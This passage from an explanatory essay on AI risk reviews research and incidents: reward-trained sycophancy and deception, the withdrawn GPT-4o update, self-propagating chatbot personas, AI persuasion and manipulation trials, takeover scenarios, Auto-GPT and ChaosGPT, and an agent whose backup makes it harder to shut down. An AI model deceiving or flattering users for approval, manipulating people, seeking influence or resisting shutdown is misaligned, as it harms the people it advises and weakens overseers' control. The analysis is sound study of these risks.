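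These results depend on the simulated users. The researchers decided which ones would reward harmful answers, and they concede that the users who enjoyed trying something harmful were unrealistic. The experiment shows what training can do if some users respond this way, but not how many real users do. It also shows that the model needed little planning, because each conversation lasted only one or two exchanges.

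### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real users to help train an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. It released the update on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that about 500 million people were then using ChatGPT each week.

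OpenAI said it had made several changes at once, including the new reward from users' ratings and changes to how the model used memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but in OpenAI's early assessment, together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This assessment does not establish how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

Before release, the new version did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because of the users' reaction. The company had therefore relied on user approval both to train the model and to judge whether the training had worked.

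By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. The update by itself was nowhere near a takeover. It had reached a huge number of people very quickly, but OpenAI removed it within days.

### The campaign to keep the model

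OpenAI took longer to retire GPT-4o altogether. It removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but users objected so strongly that it brought the model back for paying subscribers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) recounts. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some users needed more time to move their work to other models and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

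OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on February 13, 2026. By then only 0.1% of ChatGPT users chose it on a given day, though that could still mean hundreds of thousands of people. Some of them tried to build replacements, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

The campaign was still going in October, according to QbitAI's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). One supporter, posting as BlueBeba, had proposed that OpenAI publish the model's parameters so that other people could keep running it. Developers can still use GPT-4o in their own software through OpenAI's API. That access is due to end on January 14, 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). In December, Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026) still listed the shutdown.

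So GPT-4o's popularity kept it in ChatGPT for about six more months. The model need not have wanted this, since people also campaign to save old trains and television series. But it shows another way a system that only talks can become harder to switch off. The agriculture ministry couldn't remove its oracle because it needed the answers, whereas OpenAI hesitated because some of its customers were fond of the model. OpenAI could always have removed it, though, and eventually did.

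### Personas that people copy

Some users went further than asking to keep the model. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) read hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit. From April 2025, many people posted that they had "awakened" a personality in ChatGPT, usually in GPT-4o. The posts often mentioned spirals and AI consciousness.

These users also spread the personas. They posted *seeds*, prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in somebody else's chat. They also made *spores*, longer files that describe one persona so that it can continue in a new session or on another company's model. Because people carried these texts between sessions, even a chatbot without memory could keep a persona. Some users founded forums and websites, and some pasted messages back and forth between two chatbots. Many of the longer texts were explicitly meant to end up in the training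 data of future models.

Anyone can look at the posts, and the seeds are easy to test. Lopez tried a few on GPT-5, and about half produced the expected kind of persona. It is much harder to know why this happened. Lopez thinks the personas persuade people to promote the personas' own interests, and calls them parasitic when the people come to harm. Lopez considers several explanations, including that the personas are friendly, that they are making a clumsy first attempt at a takeover, and that they are parasites nobody designed, which Lopez thinks is the most likely.

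Lopez went looking for these accounts, so they don't show how common the behaviour is. Few full transcripts are public, and in those Lopez found, the user had often started with a seed. We therefore often can't tell whether the idea of spreading the persona came from the user or the chatbot.

A commenter objected that Lopez had described the texts in detail but said little about what people believed. Someone who thinks a conscious being is trapped in a chatbot might post on its behalf out of kindness. The commenter compared the post to an account of Christianity as a text that infects people, with no mention of what Christians believe. Another reader replied that one can study how a message spreads without deciding whether it is true.

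I think both points are compatible, since beliefs can explain why people copy a text, while copying determines which texts become common. Chain letters have long worked this way. Suppose there are 100 copies each of two seeds online. One asks readers to pass it on, and each copy leads to 1.2 new copies on average. The other doesn't, and each copy leads to 0.8. If only the newest copies stay in circulation, after ten rounds there will be about 620 copies of the first and 11 of the second. Most seeds in circulation would then ask people to spread them, even if no chatbot had tried to spread anything.

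### Influence in ordinary conversations

Few people post manifestos about spirals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for less conspicuous kinds of influence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. They used Claude to classify the conversations so that no researcher had to read them, and checked its ratings against human ratings on a test set.

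The study measured *disempowerment potential*, its term for a conversation's potential to leave someone with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't fit their own values. The rates below for severe cases come from Anthropic's summary.

| Kind of influence | Example of a severe case | How often severe cases occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms that the government is plotting against the user | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
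| Moral judgements | The user trusts only Claude to decide what is right | 1 in 2,100 |
| Personal actions | The user hands over many decisions across different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Milder cases were much more common. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Severe cases were rare, but Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 in which it risked seriously distorting someone's view of reality.

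Most of these conversations show only that harm was possible. In about one conversation in 2,100, the researchers found signs that people had adopted false beliefs and acted on them. In about one in 5,600, they found signs that people had acted in ways inconsistent with their values. For example, some people regretted sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret something may not go back and tell the chatbot.

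People generally invited this influence by asking Claude whether they were right or what to write, and they rarely argued with the reply. Anthropic concludes that people voluntarily gave up their judgement and that Claude went along with it. That reasonably describes most of the cases, but it is not very reassuring if the company then trains the next model on how satisfied those people were.

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share fell below average when people showed signs of having acted against their own values or judgement, but stayed above average when they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. People who choose to rate conversations may not be typical users,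 but a company that trained on such ratings would also be relying on people who chose to give them.

A preference model does not necessarily repeat users' mistakes. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial conversations that invited a disempowering reply, generated 32 replies to each, and selected the reply the model rated highest from larger and larger groups. If the model had favoured disempowering replies, their share of the selected replies would have risen as the groups grew, but it hardly changed. This is better than the 2024 experiments might have led us to expect, though it also means that the model did little to discourage such replies.

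*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people discussed a personal conflict with either a flattering model or one that didn't flatter. People who used the flattering model were less willing to try to repair the conflict, but they trusted the model more, thought its answers were better and were more likely to say they would use it again. The flattering answers were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may explain part of the effect.

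The other person in the argument doesn't rate the chatbot's answer. If the user never finds out that a better answer would have saved the friendship, the user's rating can't reflect it. These findings also give some support to Oberman's assumption that people who defer to an oracle rate it more highly, although trusting a chatbot after one conversation is very different from being unable to manage without it.

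### Telling a habit from a goal

A chatbot could flatter people because training has given it the habit, or because it aims to get approval and flattery works. To find out which, researchers could use Kenton and colleagues' test for agents: change what flattery achieves and see whether the chatbot adapts.

To test whether a chatbot flatters people out of habit or to get good ratings, researchers could stop training it and, in half of its conversations, convincingly tell it that nobody will record a rating. If flattery is only a habit, the chatbot should flatter about equally in both halves, but if it is after ratings, it should flatter less when it expects none. Researchers could also block flattery and see whether the chatbot, without further training, finds another way to win approval. The evidence that it seeks ratings would be stronger still if it accepted a bad rating today to get better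 ones next week, as an oracle in Oberman's model does when sessions are long enough.

The booking model began to discourage people from travelling once it could no longer get away with lying, but this doesn't show that it passed the second test. Its behaviour changed during training, with the filter already in place. Training produced the new tactic, and we don't know whether the finished model could have come up with it.

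Williams and colleagues also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before it replied to users. It almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and it was often willing to deceive people for their supposed benefit. On rare occasions it gave openly harmful motives. The model may have reached its answers in some other way and then produced a justification, so its written reasoning may not be evidence of a goal. The researchers compare this reasoning to the way people find reasons for what they already want to do.

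One result from Wen and colleagues fits the habit explanation a little better. They tested a detector that could recognise almost perfectly when a model deliberately trained to sabotage code was doing so. On the misleading programs from their own experiment, it did hardly better than chance. Perhaps the internal activity of the model trained to sabotage differs between sabotaging and working normally, while the other model just writes the kind of program that people approve of. This is only a guess, and the detector might have failed for a more mundane reason.

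The personas are harder to test. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up to Lopez's post, points out that descriptions of personas as parasites have mostly not been used to make predictions, and looks for some that could be tested. One could tell a persona that AI companies now delete its manifestos from their training data. If it suggested another way to spread, it would look like it had a goal of spreading, but a language model playing a character with that goal would suggest the same thing. The evidence would be stronger if the model kept trying to spread the persona while helping somebody with a tax return, with nothing in the conversation to suggest the role.

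The evidence so far favours habits, and a model acting only out of habit wouldn't resist correction. When OpenAI withdrew the April update, the model did nothing to stop it. However, repeated training on approval could keep producing new ways to win people over, even if no single version of the model searches for them. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when user tests look good. That should help if its testers notice the problems, but in Wen and colleagues' experiment, readers paid to spot wrong answers still accepted about two-thirds of them.

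## Persuasion without an agent: the scenario and the trials

Chatbots trained on approval tend to tell people what they want to hear. A political party or a company could instead use a chatbot to change what people believe. The chatbot wouldn't need goals of its own, because the party or company would supply them. In the post *Persuasion Tools: AI takeover without AGI or agency?*, Kokotajlo (2020) considered where this might lead. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI that can do most of what people can do.

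Kokotajlo lists six kinds of tool. Analysers test messages on samples of people and show a campaign which ones work. Feeders choose what people see, as search engines and social media do. Chatbots talk to people directly, and coaches read a conversation and advise someone on what to say next. He also includes drugs that make people more suggestible, and specially designed inputs that make the target agree to almost anything, though he presumes these would work only on AIs.

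A small improvement in persuasion could compound. Suppose a movement with 100,000 members grows by 10% a year, and a coach makes each recruiting attempt 30% more likely to succeed, raising its growth to 13%. After twenty years it has about 1.15 million members, compared with 670,000 without the coach. A bigger movement also has more money and data to build better tools, which its members can use on themselves to stay loyal. Kokotajlo thought the likely result was a world with fewer and stronger ideologies. A reader suggested that there might be just as many, but that each would be harder to leave, and he accepted the point.

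He expected the tools to improve gradually and defences to improve too, leaving "a deterioration of collective epistemology, but not a massive one". People would become somewhat worse at working out together what is true. He thought even this could matter a lot, because a society that reasons badly would be slower to notice and deal with dangerous AI. He gave a 5% chance that persuasion tools were a more important problem than AI alignment.

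### Whether this would be a takeover

One reader objected to the subtitle. The reader thought persuasion tools might make a catastrophe more likely or help some people gain power over others, but couldn't see why AI systems without goals would take over. Kokotajlo agreed that the subtitle was a mistake.

He still thought an unusual kind of takeover was possible. In his scenario, some people program a tool, as a joke, to persuade its users to make as many paperclips as possible. They try it on themselves, and it works so well that they keep using it to make sure they never change their minds. They then conquer the world to make paperclips. People do all the planning and fighting, but the tool keeps them committed to a goal they would otherwise have dropped. He called this scenario very unrealistic, but he did expect people to use such tools to strengthen the beliefs they already held.

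Another reader replied that paperclips would lose out to ideas that people find more attractive. The reader also thought the problem wasn't specific to AI, since any new technology can change which ideas spread. Kokotajlo agreed, but thought technology might now be changing too fast for good ideas to adapt.

In most versions of the scenario, the party that uses a chatbot to entrench its ideology ends up with the power, like the general who stages a coup using an oracle's plan. That would change if the party's members took their beliefs from the chatbot and nobody could control what it argued for anymore. Persuasion tools seem more likely to contribute to some other takeover, for example by convincing voters that a dangerous AI is safe.

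### What nine minutes of conversation can do

In 2020 there was little evidence about how well AI could change people's minds. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues have since measured this in three trials, published in *Science* as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Tens of thousands of British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a language model that was trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The trials covered 19 models and 707 issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

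The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved people by about 12 points, while an August 2024 version moved them by less than 9. The two were probably the same size, so the difference came from how OpenAI had trained the later one. Size mattered less, since training a model with ten times as much computing power added only about 1.6 points.

Models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to give lots of facts and evidence. This moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to people's moral values did worse than the simple instruction. Information about the person added less than half a point on average, which counts against the part of Kokotajlo's story where tools learn from millions of conversations which trick works on which kind of person.

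Another of the methods shows that a persuasive system needs little agency. At each turn, one model wrote at least twelve possible replies, and a second model picked the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. This raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, making the small model at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Neither model had to plan beyond the next reply. The method is also cheap enough for a small group to use.

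Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. Fact-checking rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate overall, but only 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims when it concentrated on facts. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 16 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate. The false claims were probably a by-product, because telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, explained in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a chatbot that needs a million facts will eventually "run out of good ones".

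### Candidates, policies and campaign advertisements

It is harder to change people's minds about a famous politician. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes trials that Lin and colleagues published in *Nature*. Before the 2024 US presidential election, about 2,300 Americans talked to a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the model's candidate rose by 2–3 points out of 100. Vargiu and Nai put the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one point.

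In similar trials before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, people moved about 10 points towards a candidate they had opposed, according to Science News. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the largest shift came when 500 people discussed a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts, and that people who knew less about politics were easier to persuade. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that participants knew the model would try to persuade them. That might have made some of them wary, but a chatbot outside a trial could be less open about it.

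Other trials from 2025 had less impressive results. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In the British trials, though, a conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word text. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, compared chatbots with material made by people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about as persuasive on immigration as a three-minute video of a teacher, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

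### Against champion debaters

Newer models are more persuasive than skilled people, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had models and people try to persuade strangers in text chats. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The table gives the average shift in opinion compared with people who chatted about something non-political.

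| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI that had beaten them and seen what it would have written in their place, but they still lost. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, it only tied with them. Normally it wrote about 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed down. Its advantage therefore seems to come mostly from how much it can say rather than from an unusual understanding of people.

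Readers were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether readers thought the persuader had made things up.

Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. More of the effect remained over shorter periods. About 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month in the earlier British trials, and about a third of the effect remained in the US election trial. In Chen and colleagues' experiment on immigration, more than half remained after five weeks for both the chatbot and the video.

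### From opinions to actions

People may change their opinion without acting on it. For *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to a persuasive model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

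The methods that changed opinions most differed from those that got the most signatures. Giving facts about the issue was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign, though all eight worked. Opinions changed mostly among people who didn't already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. This fits Kokotajlo's idea of movements using the tools on their own members, since a chatbot that can't make supporters agree more strongly may still get them to act. But nobody has tested what happens when a group uses such tools on its own members for years.

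AI developers also run such tests. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements. About a third read cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to Gemini, which had a hidden aim. The researchers told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear, in half of these conversations and not to deceive anyone in the other half.

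In the policy conversations, Gemini used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when told to and 8.8% when not. The instruction usually made no detectable difference to how many people changed their minds or acted. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success, though speaking ill of other groups was associated with more. Gemini's advantage over the cards was greatest for investments and smallest for health, where the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. The health cards may have been more convincing. Results in India also differed from those in the other two countries on almost every measure, so a model that seems harmless in one test could be persuasive elsewhere.

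### What this could do to an election

Suppose 10 million people vote in an election between two parties. One party gets 5% of them to talk to its chatbot, and 4% of those switch to that party. The 4% comes from News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, which reports that about one in 25 Americans in the *Nature* trials changed their voting intention. Each switch takes a vote from one party and gives it to the other, so the first party's lead grows by

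2 × 0.05 × 0.04 × 10,000,000 = 40,000 votes,

or 0.4 percentage points. If the conversations take place a month before the election and a third of the effect lasts, the gain is about 13,000 votes. With the one in ten reported for Canada and Poland, the two figures would be 100,000 and 33,000. These numbers could decide a close election but not most elections.

The calculation assumes that everyone who switches moves in the chatbot's direction and then votes as they said they would, and that the other party does nothing. If both parties reach the same number of people with equally good chatbots, the gains roughly cancel out. The most doubtful assumption is probably that 5% of voters would choose to spend several minutes discussing politics with a party's chatbot, since the researchers in these trials paid people to do it. Chen and colleagues estimate that a chatbot costs $48–74 per persuaded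 voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. However, they found ordinary campaigning much easier to scale up.

A company whose assistant people already use wouldn't have this difficulty. If half of all voters discussed the election with it and the company tilted its answers, the same assumptions would give a shift of 4 percentage points, or 1.3 after a month. The company could also keep doing it. If everyone had one such conversation a month, and a third of the effect carried over each time, the total would level off at

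1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + … = 1.5

times the effect of one conversation. Repetition would therefore keep the influence from fading away, but wouldn't make it much larger.

### A few people or millions

An AI's influence on a few powerful people may matter more than its average effect on millions of voters. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI seeking power could pick several ambitious people, help all of them, and concentrate on those who make progress. The head of an AI company would be an obvious target, because the company's models write software that runs almost everywhere. This scenario requires an AI with goals, but an answer-only system without goals could also influence a few important people. If a committee is split three to two over whether to release a new AI, changing one member's mind can reverse the decision. The system also wouldn't need to seek out a minister who already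 asks it for advice every morning.

The trials give this argument some support. In Hackenburg and colleagues' contest, 48% of people who initially opposed the statement under discussion supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the various groups of human persuaders. But these participants were giving an opinion in a survey and had nothing to lose if they were wrong, whereas a minister would have advisers, rivals and a career to protect.

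The essay reports a friend's objection that society can't be hacked suddenly the way a computer can, because people notice when somebody is gaining power and push back. The essay cites Lenin and Napoleon as people who took power anyway. A commenter doubted that arguments alone would be enough, since cult leaders such as Charles Manson also used drugs and power games. Another asked what an AI would do with its influence if it still needed people to run everything. The answer was that it could convince them that AI was safe and get them to build robots faster.

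There is some evidence that people resist persuasion by AI. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when they thought it was politically biased. Knowing that the persuader is a machine seems to help people resist less. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot that said it was an AI was just as persuasive as one that claimed to be human.

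The results so far fit Kokotajlo's modest estimate fairly well for public opinion as a whole. They provide much less evidence about persuading a few powerful people, because no trial has tested such people.

### More capable persuaders

It is hard to predict from these trials how persuasive a much more capable system would be. The trend in the 2025 British trials suggests that a model trained with a hundred times as much computing power would gain only about 3 points. A stronger model whose only advantage was making more claims would soon reach the limit of what people can read. But the trend comes from models that persuaded in roughly the same way, so it is weak evidence about a model that found much better arguments.

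The researchers also chose the topic, or let the debaters choose it, and assigned people to persuaders at random. That is the right way to measure the effect of a conversation, but it doesn't let the persuader decide whom to approach, what to ask for and when, and a capable system might gain most from those choices. It could also be right about small things for years before it gave the advice that mattered, as the agriculture ministry's oracle did, and a fourteen-minute conversation with a stranger can't test that.

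## From answers to actions: Auto-GPT and people who carry out advice

A chatbot that changes someone's mind has no further effect until that person acts. Auto-GPT is a short program that prompts a language model for the next step towards a goal, carries out that step itself, and then prompts the model again with the result. Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, released it on March 30, 2023, and within days it was the most discussed project of the year on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, according to noze's *AutoGPT*.

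ChatGPT users had been running this loop by hand, asking a question, trying the answer, and then asking another. ETCentric's *Auto-GPT Generates Social Sizzle, Ushers in Era of AI Agents* (2023) explained that a single request to Auto-GPT could replace several such prompts.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a café owner gives Auto-GPT the goal of listing three bakeries that could supply her bread, with prices. Auto-GPT writes a prompt that contains her goal, the results so far (none yet) and a list of available commands, such as searching the web, saving a file or running code. The model replies with a plan, some criticism of the plan and one command, perhaps a search for wholesale bakeries nearby. Auto-GPT picks out the command, runs the search and stores the results. It then starts the second turn by writing a new prompt that includes them.

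| Part | Where it comes from | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The user, who types it once | Three bakeries, with prices |
| Memory | Files and a searchable store that the program keeps | The search results |
| Planning | The model, one reply at a time | "Search for wholesale bakeries first" |
| Action | The program, which runs the command | The search itself |

The model works the same way here as in a chat window. It retains nothing between turns, and the same prompt would get the same kind of reply whether or not a program acted on the reply. But the model and the program together pass Kenton and colleagues' test for an agent, because the system adapts to what its actions achieve. If the search engine is down, the error message goes into the next prompt and the model will probably suggest another way to find bakeries, although nothing inside the model has changed.

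Karnofsky and Yudkowsky had argued at length about the difference between a tool and an agent. By default, Auto-GPT asked the user to approve each command, which made it roughly a tool in Karnofsky's sense. Users could turn it into an agent by changing one setting, called continuous mode, which let it run commands without approval.

### ChaosGPT

Less than a week after the release, somebody used that setting to run a version called ChaosGPT, whose goals included destroying humanity and establishing global dominance. Know Your Meme dates the first ChaosGPT video to April 5. ChaosGPT looked up powerful weapons, tried without success to recruit other AI tools, and posted on Twitter, but achieved nothing else. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, it planned to use only legal means to manipulate people.

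This failure is reassuring about the models of 2023, but not about the loop, which could work with a better model. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time, and can't recover from mistakes, will finish a fifty-step task only about 8% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will finish about 95% of the time. A better predictor can therefore make the same few lines of code go from useless to reliable. ChaosGPT also showed that someone would give such a system a terrible goal on purpose.

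### Why people turn tools into agents

The pseudonymous writer Gwern had predicted the general trend years earlier in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. One of his arguments is economic. People would rather arrive without driving than follow good directions. A person who checks every decision also limits how fast the whole process can run. If the person accounts for half the time a trading system takes to decide, even infinitely fast software could only double its speed. As the software improves, the person causes a larger share of the delay, and the reward for removing them from the process grows.

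Gwern also argues that agents learn better than tools. Suppose a laboratory wants to know the temperature at which a glue fails, to within a thousandth of the possible range. A system that has to learn from tests at random temperatures may need roughly a thousand tests. One that chooses its own tests can start in the middle and halve the range each time, so it needs about ten. AlphaGo, the Go program, first learned to predict the moves in human games, but it became superhuman by playing against itself and learning what worked. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose to do nothing but answer questions, so with enough training it should never do worse than a tool.

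The economic argument has held up very well. The argument about learning is also right, but it covers many things that aren't dangerous. Gwern counts a network's choice of which part of a picture to examine more closely as an action. A system that picks the next temperature for a glue test is choosing what to learn, but it needs no preference about what happens outside the laboratory. So the need to learn efficiently explains why developers would give up purely passive systems, but not why they would end up with systems that pursue goals in the wider world. Demand from customers who want things done explains that much better.

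### The intelligence forklift

The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts that people will build agents and find them useful. In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), he argues that most of an agent's intelligence can still sit in a part that isn't itself an agent. A person driving a forklift can lift more than a champion weightlifter, but the driver still decides what to lift. Similarly, a stock-trading agent built on GPT-4 would consist of a very large predictor and a thin layer of further training and prompts. Barak estimates that the predictor would account for 99.9% of the computing power. He expects this to remain the most efficient way to get intelligence, because nobody could train a model through trillions of small adjustments if it had to act and wait for a reward each time.

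If Barak is right, many agents with different aims could share one predictor. He thinks this makes a world of competing agents more likely than one dominant AI, though he doesn't say such a world would be safer. A commenter agreed that training for prediction mostly produces intelligence without agency, but replied that Auto-GPT showed how easily people could add the agency. The commenter also argued that competition would push people to do it.

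I don't think these two positions conflict much, because Barak describes where the intelligence comes from and Gwern describes what people will do with it. The 99.9% figure is probably out of date, since companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning in 2025. It was never a good guide to the danger, because even a very small part of a system can determine what the whole system does.

Karnofsky's 2012 forecast now looks about half right. Almost any software can still work as a tool, since anyone can use a 2026 model only for advice. But his view that we should picture advanced AI as a tool by default looked good for a few months after ChatGPT appeared and looks weak now. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to a book on AI risk, explains that AI companies are trying to build agents because their users want them. By September 2026, Claude had written more than 90% of Anthropic's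 code, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026).

### People as the other kind of wrapper

A person can do the same job as Auto-GPT by carrying out a model's suggestions and reporting the results back to it. For example, an office worker might ask a chatbot how to fix a spreadsheet, paste in the formula it suggests, and then paste the error message back into the chat. This is safer than continuous mode only if the person would refuse dangerous steps.

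Automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's advice without enough checking, makes people less likely to catch bad advice. The readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment were paid to spot wrong answers and still accepted more than 40% of them, even before the model was trained on human approval. Some of these readers may have trusted the machine, while others may have checked its argument and found it convincing. Separating the two effects would require a comparison with people who judged the same questions without any advice.

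People also have less reason to check as the advice improves. Suppose a clerk needs two minutes to check each payment that an AI recommends. If one in 200 is wrong, the clerk works nearly seven hours for every mistake found. If the AI improves until only one in 2,000 is wrong, finding each mistake takes about 67 hours. A manager would probably then reassign the clerk, just as the agriculture ministry cut back its field trials.

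Sometimes the manager would be right. Gwern describes chess contests in which people played with a computer's help. At first the grandmasters chose most moves and the computer caught blunders. By about 2007, losses were increasingly due to human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square. But in chess, everybody agrees on what counts as winning. A hospital or a ministry keeps people involved partly because the machine's measure of success may be wrong, and good scores on that measure can't show whether it is.

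### Maven and the school in Minab

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026 is a disputed example of people acting very quickly on machine advice. The US military used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combined satellite and drone images, radar signals and other data into one picture of the battlefield. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven also identified which unit was best placed to strike a target and suggested how to attack. People still gave the orders, so in this report's terms Maven was closer to a tool than to an agent.

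US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Al-Monitor (2026), or about one every 86 seconds. If ten teams had split the checking of these targets equally and done it all that day, each team would have had about 14 minutes per target. The people who checked them may have had much longer, since a military can prepare a list of fixed targets well before a war.

The places hit included an elementary school in the town of Minab, where at least 123 children died. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation that cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The officials listed overreliance on AI as a cause, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts, so the headline overstates their account.

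Other reporting points to human mistakes made long before the strike. The New York Times (2026) reported that the building had once been part of a military base, and that the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled it a military target when it passed the data on. An analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but the strike's planners missed the note, partly because the military's computer systems didn't share information. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). GZERO Media says people now tend to blame AI even without evidence that anyone used it.

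The official findings might help settle this, but the Pentagon had not released them by November 26, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), also relaying Bloomberg, reported in October that the review had been nearly complete for months and would stay unpublished until after the November 3 elections. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, said a few days later that the investigation was continuing.

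On the present evidence, a wrong label seems to have been the main cause, and any adviser who trusted it would have recommended the same strike. Speed could still have mattered, because an analyst with more time might have looked at a recent photograph and seen a playground. None of this gave Maven any power of its own, and the military could have stopped using it. But if the military went back to spending a day checking each target, it would strike far fewer of them, and few commanders would choose that in the middle of a war.

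### A safe model inside an unsafe system

Auto-GPT and Maven both show that a system can do things no one would expect from its central part alone. Suppose a company tells an agent like Auto-GPT to keep its website running for a year. The model suggests keeping a spare copy of the whole program on another machine, because competent plans for this sort of job usually include a backup, and the program makes the copy. When the company later switches off the first machine, the second keeps running, so the system as a whole has become harder to turn off even though the model has no wish to survive.

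So even a proof that a model has no goals would not show that a product built from it has none. Some of the model's properties carry over. A model that refuses to write malware will usually refuse inside a loop too, and ChaosGPT's respect for the law probably came from its model's training. But it depends on the other rows of the table whether the whole system pursues a goal, remembers it and can act on it. Developers have to test the model together with its tools and stored memory, and repeat the tests when they change either. They can also put a check between the model's suggestion and the action, as LawZero proposes to do. Neither measure helps with plans too complex for anyone to check, or with a user who writes a new loop at home.

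### What to hand over

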